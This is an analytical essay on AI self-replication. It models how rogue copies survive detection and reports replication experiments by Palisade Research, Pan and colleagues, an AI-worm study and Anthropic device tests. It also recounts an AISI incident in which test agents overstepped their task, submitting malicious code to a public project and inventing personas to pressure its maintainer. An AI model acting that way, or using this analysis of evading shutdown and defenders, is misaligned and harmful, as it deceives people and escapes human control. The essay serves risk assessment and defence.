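A copy has to pass an identity check only when someone asks for one, but it has to avoid being shut down for as long as it runs. If the risk of shutdown is a constant 2% a day, 98% of copies survive the first day, about half survive 34 days, 16% (0.98^90) survive 90 days, and only about one in 1,600 survives a year.

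The risk probably isn't the same for every copy. If half of all copies are careless and face a 10% daily risk, while the other half face 0.5%, the average risk on the first day is 5.25%. If every copy faced that average risk each day, fewer than 1% would last 90 days. With the split, 32% last that long, because nearly all the careless copies disappear early and most of the others remain. A high rate of early detection can therefore make defenders overconfident.

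Having more copies may help or hurt, depending on what the defenders learn when they find one. The table gives the chance that at least one copy is still running after 90 days.

| Number of copies | Defenders find each copy independently (2% a day each) | A single event removes all copies at once (2% a day in total) | Finding any one copy exposes the rest (2% a day each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
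| 3 | 41% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 83% | 16% | 1 in 79 million |

The middle column might describe a new scanning tool that recognises software common to all the copies. In the last column, each copy gives defenders another chance to find the signature, the common feature that identifies them all. Real cases would probably fall between the extremes. If only one discovery in 20 revealed a usable signature, ten copies would begin with a 1% daily risk of all being lost at once, in addition to their separate risks.

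An agent could replace the copies it loses, but it would face the same obstacles again, since each replacement may involve another payment and another seller. If it loses 2% of its copies a day, keeping ten running for 90 days takes about 18 replacements. If each replacement had a 5% chance of exposing the whole group, the agent would have about a 40% chance of making all 18 without being exposed.

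*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts that selection would favour copies that are better at earning money or avoiding detection, and warns that people might permanently lose control. Differences between copies would also make a single detection signature less effective. But if defenders remove copies faster than the copies can replace themselves, the population may die out before it improves much, so the speed of the first response matters a great deal.

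METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, where payment and identity checks hardly matter. These agents often have an employee's permissions and access to the company's machines. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says it is plausible that they had both the ability and a reason to launch a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without people's knowledge. According to Wiblin, they were much worse at keeping such a deployment hidden.

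METR's David Rein, who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's defences from the inside, estimated that the company would catch a badly misaligned model within days or at most weeks if it tried to do anything substantial. If half of such attempts were caught within a week, the risk of detection would be about 9% a day, and only one in 7,400 would last 90 days. That estimate applies to one company, whose staff can inspect their own systems. A copy on a stranger's server might face much less scrutiny, and newer models may be better at hiding.

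### An agent that invented identities

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had acted against real people during one of its tests. The agents were trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, not to replicate, but the incident involved false identities, detection and failures shared between agents.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world and repeated that conclusion in an October follow-up (AISI, 2026).

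The agent created accounts but didn't persuade the person whose approval it needed. Opening an account on a website is much easier than satisfying a bank, so the incident doesn't show that agents can pass a serious identity check. The refusal also doesn't show that this kind of deception will keep failing. AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, and that the outcome depended on people being alert. After the maintainer challenged the code, the agent considered returning under a new identity.

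The attempt ended after unusual network traffic set off an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Within an hour, the Institute had stopped every run of the evaluation and isolated the machines involved. One agent's traffic therefore ended the runs of all the others, as in the last column of the table above. One agent had also left accounts and materials that later agents found and used. Sharing accounts saves each agent from having to obtain its own, but it also gives investigators a connection to follow. Because of these links, the ten runs are not ten independent examples of the behaviour.

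The conditions were unusual because the Institute had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means. The Institute also controlled the machines, as a cloud provider's security staff would but most other potential victims would not. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that describing such agents as going rogue can obscure the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, considered the incident very serious because agents from more than one developer had repeatedly used methods that nobody had authorised. The agents did not have to overcome the barriers that the Institute had removed, but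 nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

### Hardening a step that no route avoids

Defenders can sometimes lower an agent's chance of success more by adding an imperfect check to a step that every route requires than by closing one route completely. An agent with three independent routes that each work 20% of the time has a 49% chance of succeeding. Closing one route lowers that to 36%. Leaving all three open but adding a shared check that stops the agent half the time lowers it to 24%.

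Getting access to its weights is a hard step for a model whose developer keeps them private. Wiblin reports that Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve such access. This precaution has no effect for a model that anyone can download.

Identity checks at cloud providers would cover more models, but the rules are incomplete. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers of rented computing, and their resellers, verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have to investigate a customer's foreign owners, including anyone with a stake of at least 25%, according to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. The rule would also apply to free and trial services, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024). That would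 close a gap, since an agent without money would look for free computing first.

The proposal had not become law when AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, collected its copy in March 2025, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still lists it as not enacted. A newer American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions by using chips in third countries, according to the announcement from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It concerns the customer's nationality, which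 is a separate question from whether a person is behind the account.

Even if the 2024 proposal took effect, it would require checks only on foreign customers of American providers and their resellers. An agent could still run on a home computer or through an account that someone had connected for it. Wherever it ran, it would have to avoid being shut down. Raising the daily risk of shutdown from 2% to 5% would lower a single copy's chance of lasting 90 days from 16% to 1%, and the chance that at least one of ten independent copies lasts that long from 83% to just under 10%. No single organisation could raise the risk everywhere, because cloud companies, model providers and the owners of home computers each see only some of the places where a copy might run.

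## Running the whole chain: Palisade Research's replication experiment

An agent that breaks into a computer does not have to pay for it or pass an identity check. Palisade Research tested this route to replication from start to finish, which measures overall success directly instead of estimating it from separate scores. The researchers also recorded how far each run got, which shows which step was most likely to fail and what happened when newer models got better at it.

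### Copying when someone else supplies the machine

An early experiment did not require AI systems to break into a machine. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, combined each of 32 downloadable language models with a harness and told each resulting system to copy itself onto a second machine. The prompt contained the login details for obtaining that machine. The system then had to transfer its files, install any missing software, and start the model and the harness. A trial succeeded only if both were running on the second machine and answered a greeting.

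Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two, built on Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded seven times. Some of the other 21 may also have been able to copy themselves, since a system with a 10% chance of success fails all ten trials 35% of the time.

Success depended heavily on how well a system handled problems such as a failed command. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the more capable models, overcame about 90% of them. Mistral Nemo, which never succeeded, overcame them at only about half Mistral Large's rate. Such differences compound over a run. If a system must solve five problems, a 90% success rate on each gives it a 59% chance of solving them all, while a 45% rate gives it less than 2%.

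OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported little success on related tasks with stronger models. Pan and colleagues suggest that those companies had not drawn out their models' full abilities. But their own test also helped the models, because the files each system had to copy included scripts for starting the model, and the prompt included login details for a second machine. The 70% is therefore a conditional success rate for the later part of the chain.

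### Adding the break-in

In May 2026 the security research lab Palisade Research published an experiment in which the agent had to get into the second machine by itself. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* covers more than 1,000 runs, most on isolated networks. The target machine had a deliberate security flaw and no defences. In the prompt, Palisade named the target and told the agent to take control of it and set up a working copy there, but did not identify the flaw.

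Palisade recorded a fixed sequence of milestones: reaching the target, gaining access, copying the weights, starting the copy and getting a reply from it, with a few smaller ones in between. Palisade counted a run as a success if the copy replied, whether or not the copy could attack another machine.

Alibaba's Qwen models copied their own weights. Min explains in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that the Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B instead, because their own weights are not publicly available. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure how well those models can install a copy of another model, but not whether they can obtain their own weights.

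The table follows Qwen3.5-122B through the 47 runs in which it did not refuse the task.

| Stage | Runs that passed, of those that reached it | Conditional success rate | Share of the 47 runs remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the target | 45 of 47 | 96% | 96% |
| Gaining access | 30 of 45 | 67% | 64% |
| Handing over to a second agent | 15 of 30 | 50% | 32% |
| Finding the weights | 12 of 15 | 80% | 26% |
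| Copying the weights | 9 of 12 | 75% | 19% |
| Starting the copy | 9 of 9 | 100% | 19% |
| Getting a reply | 9 of 9 | 100% | 19% |

Multiplying the conditional success rates gives 0.96 × 0.67 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 19%, which matches the nine successes in 47 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 10% to 33%.

The handoff was the least reliable step. Once the first agent had gained access, it was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying, but a second agent started in only half of the runs. A perfect handoff would have doubled the overall success rate to 38%, other things being equal.

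Palisade had added this handoff itself. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and dividing the work let the second agent start with an empty context. The Claude and GPT models had enough room to do everything in one session, so their runs had no handoff. Qwen3.5-122B's least reliable step was therefore part of the harness, and organising the work differently could avoid it.

Which step is weakest also depends on how researchers divide the task. "Gaining access" in the table combines three of Palisade's milestones, which had success rates of 76%, 91% and 97%, so it looks harder than any one of them. If the handoff and the search for the weights were a single step, its success rate would be 12 of 30, or 40%. Dividing the chain differently doesn't change the end-to-end rate of 19%.

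After gaining access, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 9 of 30 runs, or 30%. Qwen2.5-32B, an older and much smaller model, succeeded in 70% of runs when Pan and colleagues gave it a machine. The gap probably reflects differences in the task rather than the newer model being worse at copying files. The newer model had to manage a handoff and move a larger set of weights, and it did not start with the same scripts. Multiplying the access rate from one experiment by the copying rate from another could therefore give a very misleading estimate of overall success.

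Palisade attributes most failures after the handoff to slow transfers or to the second agent running out of room for text, rather than to a lack of skill. If that is right, a longer time limit or a better harness could raise the success rate without changing the model.

Two smaller models tended to fail at different steps. Qwen3.6-35B gained access in 25 of 31 runs (81%) but produced a working copy in only four (13%). Qwen3.6-27B gained access in 28 of 48 runs (58%) but produced a working copy in 16 (33%), largely because it managed the handoff in 27 of 28 runs, compared with 10 of 25 for Qwen3.6-35B. A benchmark that tested only hacking would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for replication. An agent that gained access as often as Qwen3.6-35B and completed the remaining steps as often as Qwen3.6-27B would succeed 46% of the time. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating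 without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that small models, with up to 30 billion parameters, can complete many of the steps of replication but make mistakes when they combine them.

### How the weakest link moved between Claude models

Palisade ran the same test with the same harness on three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus, so the differences in results come mainly from the models. The table again leaves out refusals.

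| Stage | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the target and gaining access | 36 of 36 | 37 of 37 | 35 of 36 |
| Finding the weights | 35 of 36 | 37 of 37 | 35 of 35 |
| Copying the weights | 8 of 35 (23%) | 32 of 37 (86%) | 35 of 35 (100%) |
| Starting the copy | 4 of 8 (50%) | 26 of 32 (81%) | 34 of 35 (97%) |
| Getting a reply | 2 of 4 (50%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 29 of 34 (85%) |
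| Whole chain | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The models had little trouble gaining access to these easy targets. Opus 4 mostly failed at copying the weights. Opus 4.5 was much better at that, but its end-to-end success rate rose only to 16%, because most of the copies it started never replied. Opus 4.6 got a reply from most of its copies, and its end-to-end rate rose to 81%.

Progress was less sudden than the whole-chain results suggest. The whole-chain success rate rose by ten percentage points between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, a difference that could easily be chance with so few successes, and then by 65 points in the three months before Opus 4.6. But the share of runs that got as far as starting a copy had already risen from 11% with Opus 4 to 70% with Opus 4.5, and it reached 94% with Opus 4.6. Most of the improvement in the earlier steps had therefore happened by November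 2025. It barely raised the whole-chain success rate at the time because many runs still failed at the last step.

If Opus 4.5 had got replies as often as Opus 4.6 did, with nothing else changed, its end-to-end success rate would have been 26/37 × 29/34, or 60%. The next table does the same for other models, replacing each model's success rate at its weakest step with Opus 4.6's rate at that step.

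| Model | Weakest link | Actual success | Success with Opus 4.6's rate at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Copying the weights (8 of 35) | 6% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Getting a reply (6 of 26) | 16% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | Starting the copy (0 of 20) | 0% | Unknown |
| GPT-5.4 | Starting the copy (12 of 29) | 33% | 78% |

Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 both had low success rates, but with perfect copying, Opus 4.5 would have succeeded more than half the time. Opus 4 would still have failed about three times in four, because it was also unreliable at starting the copy and getting a reply.

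GPT-5 is the clearest example of a single step keeping the overall success rate at zero. It gained access in 45 of 47 runs and copied the weights in 20, but it never started a copy, so we can't tell from these runs how often its copies would have replied. Google DeepMind's prepared starting states were meant to fill this kind of gap. The next model, GPT-5.1, started one copy in 85 runs, and that copy didn't reply. GPT-5.4 started 12 copies in 36 runs, and all 12 replied.

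These replacements are rough because they assume that the two models had done equally good work before the step in question. If an Opus 4.5 copy failed to reply because the agent had installed it incorrectly, the installation would need fixing, even though the failure appeared at the end of the chain. Some of the rates also come from very few runs. Opus 4's 50% at the last step is two successes in four attempts, too few to show that it was better than Opus 4.5 at getting a reply.

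The newest of these Claude and GPT models dates from March 2026, so today's best models would probably do better on the same targets.

### Refusals and skipped milestones

All the success rates above exclude runs where the model refused the task. Counting those runs as failures changes some results a great deal.

| Model | Refusals | Success excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
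| Qwen3.5-122B | 77 of 124 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 of 82 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 40 | 81% | 72.5% |

A refusal can be treated as a failure at an extra step at the start of the chain. Qwen3.5-122B passed that step in 47 of 124 runs, or 38%, a lower pass rate than at the handoff. Multiplying 38% by 19% gives the 7% in the last column. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B were equally successful when they attempted the task, but because GPT-5.4 refused more often, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy at nearly twice the rate across all runs.

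The success rate excluding refusals better measures what a model can do. Including refusals gives a rate closer to how often Palisade's prompts led to a working copy, but that rate doesn't generalize well to other prompts. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time in the first round of tests, never in 114 runs of the second, and 78% of the time in the third. Palisade thinks the name of the third target, which appeared in the prompt, caused the high refusal rate there.

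Refusals are also a weak barrier because the user can ask again, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out that further training can remove them from a downloadable model. An agent that set out to replicate on its own initiative would have no request to refuse.

In the second round, Palisade's table lists 90 runs that logged in to the target and 107 that gained full control of it. Dividing the two gives a conditional success rate of 119%, which can't be a real probability. The rate exceeds 100% because the second target had a different flaw, which let an agent gain full control without passing the login milestone. At least 17 runs did so.

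Logging in was therefore not a required step for that target, and its success rate did not limit the success of the whole chain. Only 79% of the 114 runs logged in, but 94% gained full control. Multiplying all the published rates still gives the correct end-to-end result, ten successes in 114 runs or 8.8%, because the counts cancel. A researcher who noticed the impossible rate and reduced it to 100% would get 7.4%. The difference is small, but Højmark and colleagues' milestone estimates were low for the same reason, because their agents also reached their goals without passing every milestone. Treating all the ways of gaining access as one stage avoids this error.

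Milestones can also occur out of order. GPT-5.1 found the weights in 78 runs but gained access to the target in 77, because the weights were on its own machine and it could look for them first.

### The steps that Palisade supplied

Palisade's setup made some steps of autonomous replication easier and removed others, so the 81% success rate does not mean that Opus 4.6 could replicate onto 81% of the computers it tried to break into.

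| Condition in the experiment | Step that it removed or made easier |
|---|---|
| The target had a deliberate flaw and no defences | Breaking into a protected system without being noticed |
| The prompt named the target | Finding a machine that the agent could break into |
| The target had suitable chips and enough disk space | Obtaining hardware that could run the model |
| The weights were already on the agent's machine | Obtaining the weights, for a model whose developer keeps them private |
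| The run succeeded as soon as the copy replied | Keeping the copy running |

Palisade expects the main real-world bottleneck to be finding servers that have suitable chips and that an agent can both reach and break into. An agent could try many machines, however, so a low chance of success on each one would not necessarily stop it. Suppose that one machine in 100 is suitable and open to attack, and that Opus 4.6 succeeds on 81% of those. Its chance of success is then 0.81% per machine. If failures had no consequences, it would need to try about 120 machines on average. If one failure in 100 led someone to shut it down, its chance of ever succeeding would be 45%. If one in 20 did, the chance would be 14%. These numbers are invented, because an experiment without defenders could not measure how often a failed attempt would get the agent shut down.

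Real defences would also make each attempt less likely to succeed. The researchers accept that hardened defences would stop most attempts immediately, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. They expect these defences to stop fewer attempts as agents get better at hacking, but AI can help defenders too. Scientific American reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said its own AI had been integral to detecting an AI-led attack on the company.

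Outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that replication would go unnoticed, because moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. Palisade agrees that large transfers are a visible sign, but doubts that people would respond quickly enough. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry report that Palisade cites.

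If detection takes a median of ten days, it would seldom prevent a copy from starting, but it would usually prevent that copy from running for months. Assuming a constant risk of detection, a copy would have a 0.3% chance of being detected in the first hour and a one in 512 chance of lasting 90 days. Even if the large transfer raised the risk in the first hour to 30%, Opus 4.6's success rate would fall only from 81% to 56%.

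The experts also cited model size as an obstacle. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too much computing power. This objection is weaker for small models. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% of its attempts, using a single data-centre chip that rents for one or two dollars an hour. Few servers on the internet have such a chip, but Palisade notes that their number is growing.

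Watkins and Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School also stressed that the attacks used familiar methods. Casanova-Mazet described the result as "a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another). That is a fair reason to find the experiment less dramatic, but it gives little reason to expect replication to fail, because familiar methods can still work.

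The agents also copied themselves only because the researchers told them to. Watkins considers criminals who use AI agents a more realistic near-term concern than a model that spreads on its own. Palisade's results apply more directly to the criminal case, because a criminal could choose the target, supply the weights and tell the agent to copy itself, as the researchers did.

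## Copies that make further copies: an AI worm and Anthropic's tests on home devices

Palisade counted a run as a success once the new copy replied. For replication to continue, each new copy must make another. Replication soon stops if every copy gets only one attempt, but copies that can make many attempts can spread even when most attempts fail.

### A single line of copies

In Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 33% of its attempts. A line of successive copies is a conjunctive task in which each generation is a step. If each copy had one attempt with a 33% chance of success, a line would reach three generations 3.6% of the time (0.33^3) and ten generations about once in 65,000 tries.

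*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that the larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs on the first of three successive hops, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. Multiplying these rates gives about one chance in 1,000 of completing all three. Counting refusals as failures lowers the chance to about one in 12,000, mainly because the model refused so often at the third hop.

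Palisade saved a successful copy after each hop and started the next set of runs from there, so it didn't need a single run to succeed at every hop. Each hop also used a different target with a different flaw, so the success rates may have fallen because the later targets were harder, rather than because the copies got worse with each generation.

Palisade also ran one chain without saved copies. Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. Palisade stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working. The researchers had prepared a vulnerable machine for each hop and directed each copy to it. A single chain shows that this is possible, but not how often it would happen.

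### When each copy gets many attempts

The average number of successors per copy is the number of attempts a copy makes multiplied by the success rate per attempt. Thirty attempts at 5% each give an average of 1.5 successors. If every copy averages 1.5, one copy leads to an average of 58 in the tenth generation. If each copy made only one attempt at the same 5% success rate, a line of copies would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching the third generation.

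An average above one makes growth possible but does not guarantee it, because the first few copies may all fail. Let R be the average number of successors and q the chance that a line started by one copy eventually dies out. If the first copy has k successors, the line dies out only if all k of their lines do, which has probability q^k. The number of successors roughly follows a Poisson distribution when a copy makes many independent attempts with a small chance of success each. Averaging q^k over that distribution gives

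q = e^(−R(1 − q)).

For R = 1.5 the solution is q = 0.42, so the line survives 58% of the time. The first copy has no successors in 22% of cases, which accounts for about half of the cases where the line dies out. The table assumes a 5% success rate per attempt and an unlimited supply of targets.

| Attempts per copy | Successors per copy (R) | Average copies in tenth generation | Survival of a line from one copy | Survival of at least one line from ten copies |
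|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |
| 22 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 18% | 86% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 58 | 58% | 99.98% |
| 40 | 2 | 1,024 | 80% | almost 100% |

If each copy gets 22 attempts instead of 18, a group of ten copies goes from certain extinction to an 86% chance of survival. A small change in the success rate per attempt would have the same effect. It is therefore risky to dismiss replication on the grounds that a model usually fails, without also knowing how many attempts each copy would get.

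The calculation relies on several assumptions that may not hold in practice, including that each copy makes a fixed number of attempts. If each attempt, successful or not, carries a 5% risk that someone finds and removes the copy, a copy averages about 16 attempts instead of 30, and 0.79 successors instead of 1.5, so the line eventually dies out. With no other limit on attempts, R is p/d, where p is the chance of success per attempt and d is the chance of removal per attempt. The population can grow only if p is greater than d.

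Copies can also run out of targets. If they choose machines at random and R starts at 1.5, R falls below one once they have taken more than a third of the machines. It falls below one sooner if they take the easiest machines first.

Finally, attempts on the same network may fail together. Suppose attempts succeed half the time on one network in ten and never on the others. The average success rate is still 5%, and 30 attempts still give an average of 1.5 successors, but a line of copies that cannot leave its network dies out at least 90% of the time.

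### A worm on a 33-machine test network

Computer worms are the usual example of this kind of growth. An ordinary worm exploits a fixed list of security flaws, so patching them stops every copy. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that used a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine. A patch for one flaw would therefore protect only some of its targets. The model dates from 2025, can be downloaded, and fits on a single data-centre chip.

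The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including Linux and Windows systems and internet-connected devices. They repeated the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time. The table shows what happened in the average attempt on a machine.

| Stage | Conditional success rate | Share of attempts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the machine's flaw | 82% | 82% |
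| Gaining full control | 54% | 44% |
| Installing and starting a copy | 88% | 39% |

Gaining control was the least reliable step. In two thirds of the failures at that step, the agent had identified the flaw and chosen a suitable approach but made mistakes in the code. The 44% success rate gives extra weight to difficult machines, because those collected more failed attempts. When the researchers weighted all machines equally, the success rate was a little over 50%.

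The worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, and reached as many as seven generations. Most attempts failed, but the worm could still take most of the network because different copies retried the same machines. Retries worked better on some machines than on others. If every attempt had had an independent 39% chance of success, five attempts per machine would have taken 92% of the network. The worm identified about 31 flaws per run, so it had usually identified the flaws in the remaining machines but still could not copy itself to them.

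These totals do not show how fast the worm would spread on a larger network. Each run averaged 21.4 agents, including the original, and 20.4 of them were successors, or 0.95 successors per agent. This average is below one in any outbreak that starts with one copy and stops, however fast it grew at first. A better measure would be the number of successors per copy while targets were still plentiful. On this network, growth was roughly steady at first, then slowed as the easier machines ran out.

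The researchers gave the worm a lot of help. Every machine had at least one deliberate flaw, and none had antivirus software or an active defence. The harness divided the work into phases, stopped the agent from repeating failed approaches and supplied guidance on known flaws. It also included ready-made tools for installing a copy. Without those tools, the agent consistently made installation errors, so the 88% partly reflects the harness.

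The main experiment also left out one step of full replication, installing the model's weights. To save chips, the researchers ran the language model on a shared pool of their own, and new copies sent their requests there. In a separate test on machines with suitable chips, the worm installed both itself and the model in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). If that rate carried over, 30% of attempts would produce a copy with its own model, but only five of the 33 machines were meant to represent computers with such chips.

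Guan and colleagues also left out features that would have made the worm more dangerous, such as ways to hide. Their paper omits details of the tools and how the agent reasons. The code is restricted, though they are arranging access for vetted specialists. Because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code, they confirmed its results by inspecting the machines directly instead of relying on its logs.

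A real network would have fewer vulnerable machines. If only one machine in ten had a flaw the worm could use, the success rate would fall from 39% to 3.9%, and each successor would take about 26 attempts. The worm could then spread only if the risk of removal, which the experiment did not measure, was below 3.9% per attempt.

### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

The need for data-centre chips limits the number of possible targets. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, researchers at Anthropic, examined whether small models could do without these chips by spreading across cheap internet-connected devices. They tested parts of the process in separate experiments, none of which combined them all.

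In one of Anthropic's tests, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 ran on 15 Android television boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the whole model, according to Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026). People set up the boxes, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). The experiment therefore tested whether the hardware could run the model, not whether an AI could install it.

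The boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. GLM-5.2, a much larger model, used an average of 43,000 tokens per task on a general index of AI ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). The boxes would take about 31 hours to produce that many tokens.

Unless spare boxes hold the same parts of the model, a copy split across many devices also needs every one of them to stay on. If each box has a 1% chance of being unplugged on a given day, all 15 stay on for the day only 86% of the time, and half of such copies would stop within five days.

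In a second experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters installed a language model and got it running on eight of nine types of hardware. 量子位 identifies the installer as Qwen3.5-9B and the installed model as Llama-3.1-8B. The ability to install a model is important for spreading across unfamiliar devices, but installation is only one of the steps.

The end-to-end test used eight cloud computers set up to resemble Android devices. The agent had to find the machines, copy itself to each one and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Stronger models also passed, but GLM-5.2 was the only downloadable model that did, according to Nolan.

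The machines were open to the agent without a login, so the test covers what an agent can do once it has access. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports that the researchers call the results an upper bound for this reason, and quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". With only five trials, the true rate of reaching all eight machines could be between about 28% and 99%.

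GLM-5.2 also did not have to fit on the kind of device simulated in the test. It has 744 billion parameters, while the model it installed had 8 billion. As in Palisade's tests with Claude and GPT, the result measures how well a strong model can install a smaller one. A replicator made only of small models would have to do the same work with less ability.

Multiplication could explain much of why models with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the steps but not the whole sequence. Suppose a small model passes each of four steps 89% of the time. It would complete all four on one machine 63% of the time, but on seven machines in a row only 4% of the time. The fruit-fly study also found that agents can do worse on a step when it comes in the middle of a longer task.

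But a population of copies may need only occasional successes to grow. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) describes small models as unable to complete the full process reliably. A model that succeeded 5% of the time and could try 30 times would still average 1.5 successors. A better test for small models would therefore measure how often they succeed and what they lose when they fail, as well as whether they can finish every machine on a network.

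Later copies may also do better than earlier ones. When small models left notes for their successors, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. With two attempts per copy and no other obstacles, that would raise R from 0.9 to almost 1.7. The population would benefit only if it survived its first generations, and a mistake in the notes could spread as easily as good advice.

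### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small downloadable models would match the ability of GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. They added that small replicators carrying their own weights might be possible soon after. GLM-5.2 led Artificial Analysis's ranking of downloadable models in June 2026, so for the forecast to hold, a model with at most one twenty-fifth as many parameters would have to catch up in little more than six months.

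Palisade's results make rapid progress plausible. Qwen3.5-35B gained access to the target in 36% of its runs and produced no working copies in 25 attempts. Its successor of the same size gained access in 81% and produced four copies in 31 attempts. The rise in copies could be due to chance, but the rise in access is too large to be explained that way.

By one measure, small models had already passed the threshold. Qwen3.6-27B completed Palisade's three-hop chain in May, five months before the forecast. But it ran on data-centre chips, and each target had suitable hardware. Anthropic's test required models to handle cheaper devices and a network of several machines, so the two results are compatible. Because the results depend on the hardware, calling a model "capable of replication" means little without describing the machines.

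Even a small model that matched GLM-5.2 on Anthropic's test would not necessarily spread in the real world. It would still need enough computing power to run itself and access to devices that, unlike the test machines, require a login. Suppose one device in 50 is as open as the test machines were, and the agent always succeeds on those. A copy that needs 15 devices would have to try an average of 750 for each successor. Many of those attempts might fail quickly, but each could attract attention. A model that fits on one device would need an average of only 50 attempts, but it would probably be less capable. In one informal trial of a very small model, with 1 billion parameters, Saxton ran it on a small home computer, and it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

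Cheap devices are slow, which would give defenders more time. Zhou and Freeman expect a population to take days to double. If it doubled every three days, removing 21% of the copies each day would keep it from growing. If it doubled every 54 minutes, the average time per hop in Palisade's four-machine chain, defenders would have to remove half the copies every 54 minutes. But copies in people's homes could be hard to find, and no single company could switch them all off. 量子位 mentions an earlier network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly television boxes and routers. At 15 devices per copy, that network could have held about 133,000 copies. A single copy could grow to that number in about 51 days if the population doubled every three days without losses.

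Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the prompts had told them to spread, and that the machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, adding that it still had not demonstrated the headline claim. Kurtzer is right that no experiment showed a small model spreading by itself across real home devices. His objections are weaker against the forecast, which concerns future models, and a willing criminal could give the instruction to spread.

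More recent comparisons of AI models do not settle whether the forecast is on course, because they concern the strongest downloadable models. The forecast depends on how quickly models with 30 billion parameters or fewer catch up with GLM-5.2. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best commercial models on 3 December. On cybersecurity skills, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best downloadable model, GLM-5.3, matched what the commercial leaders could do six or seven months earlier.

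## Multiplying stages in a forecast: Nate Silver's 2015 estimate for Donald Trump

In the copying experiments, researchers could count how many runs passed each step. Nobody can do that for an event that happens only once, so forecasters sometimes divide it into stages, guess the chance of passing each one, and multiply those chances. Although the multiplication is sound, the guesses may all be wrong in the same direction. A well-known forecast of this kind was made for the 2016 US presidential election.

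### Six stages at 50%

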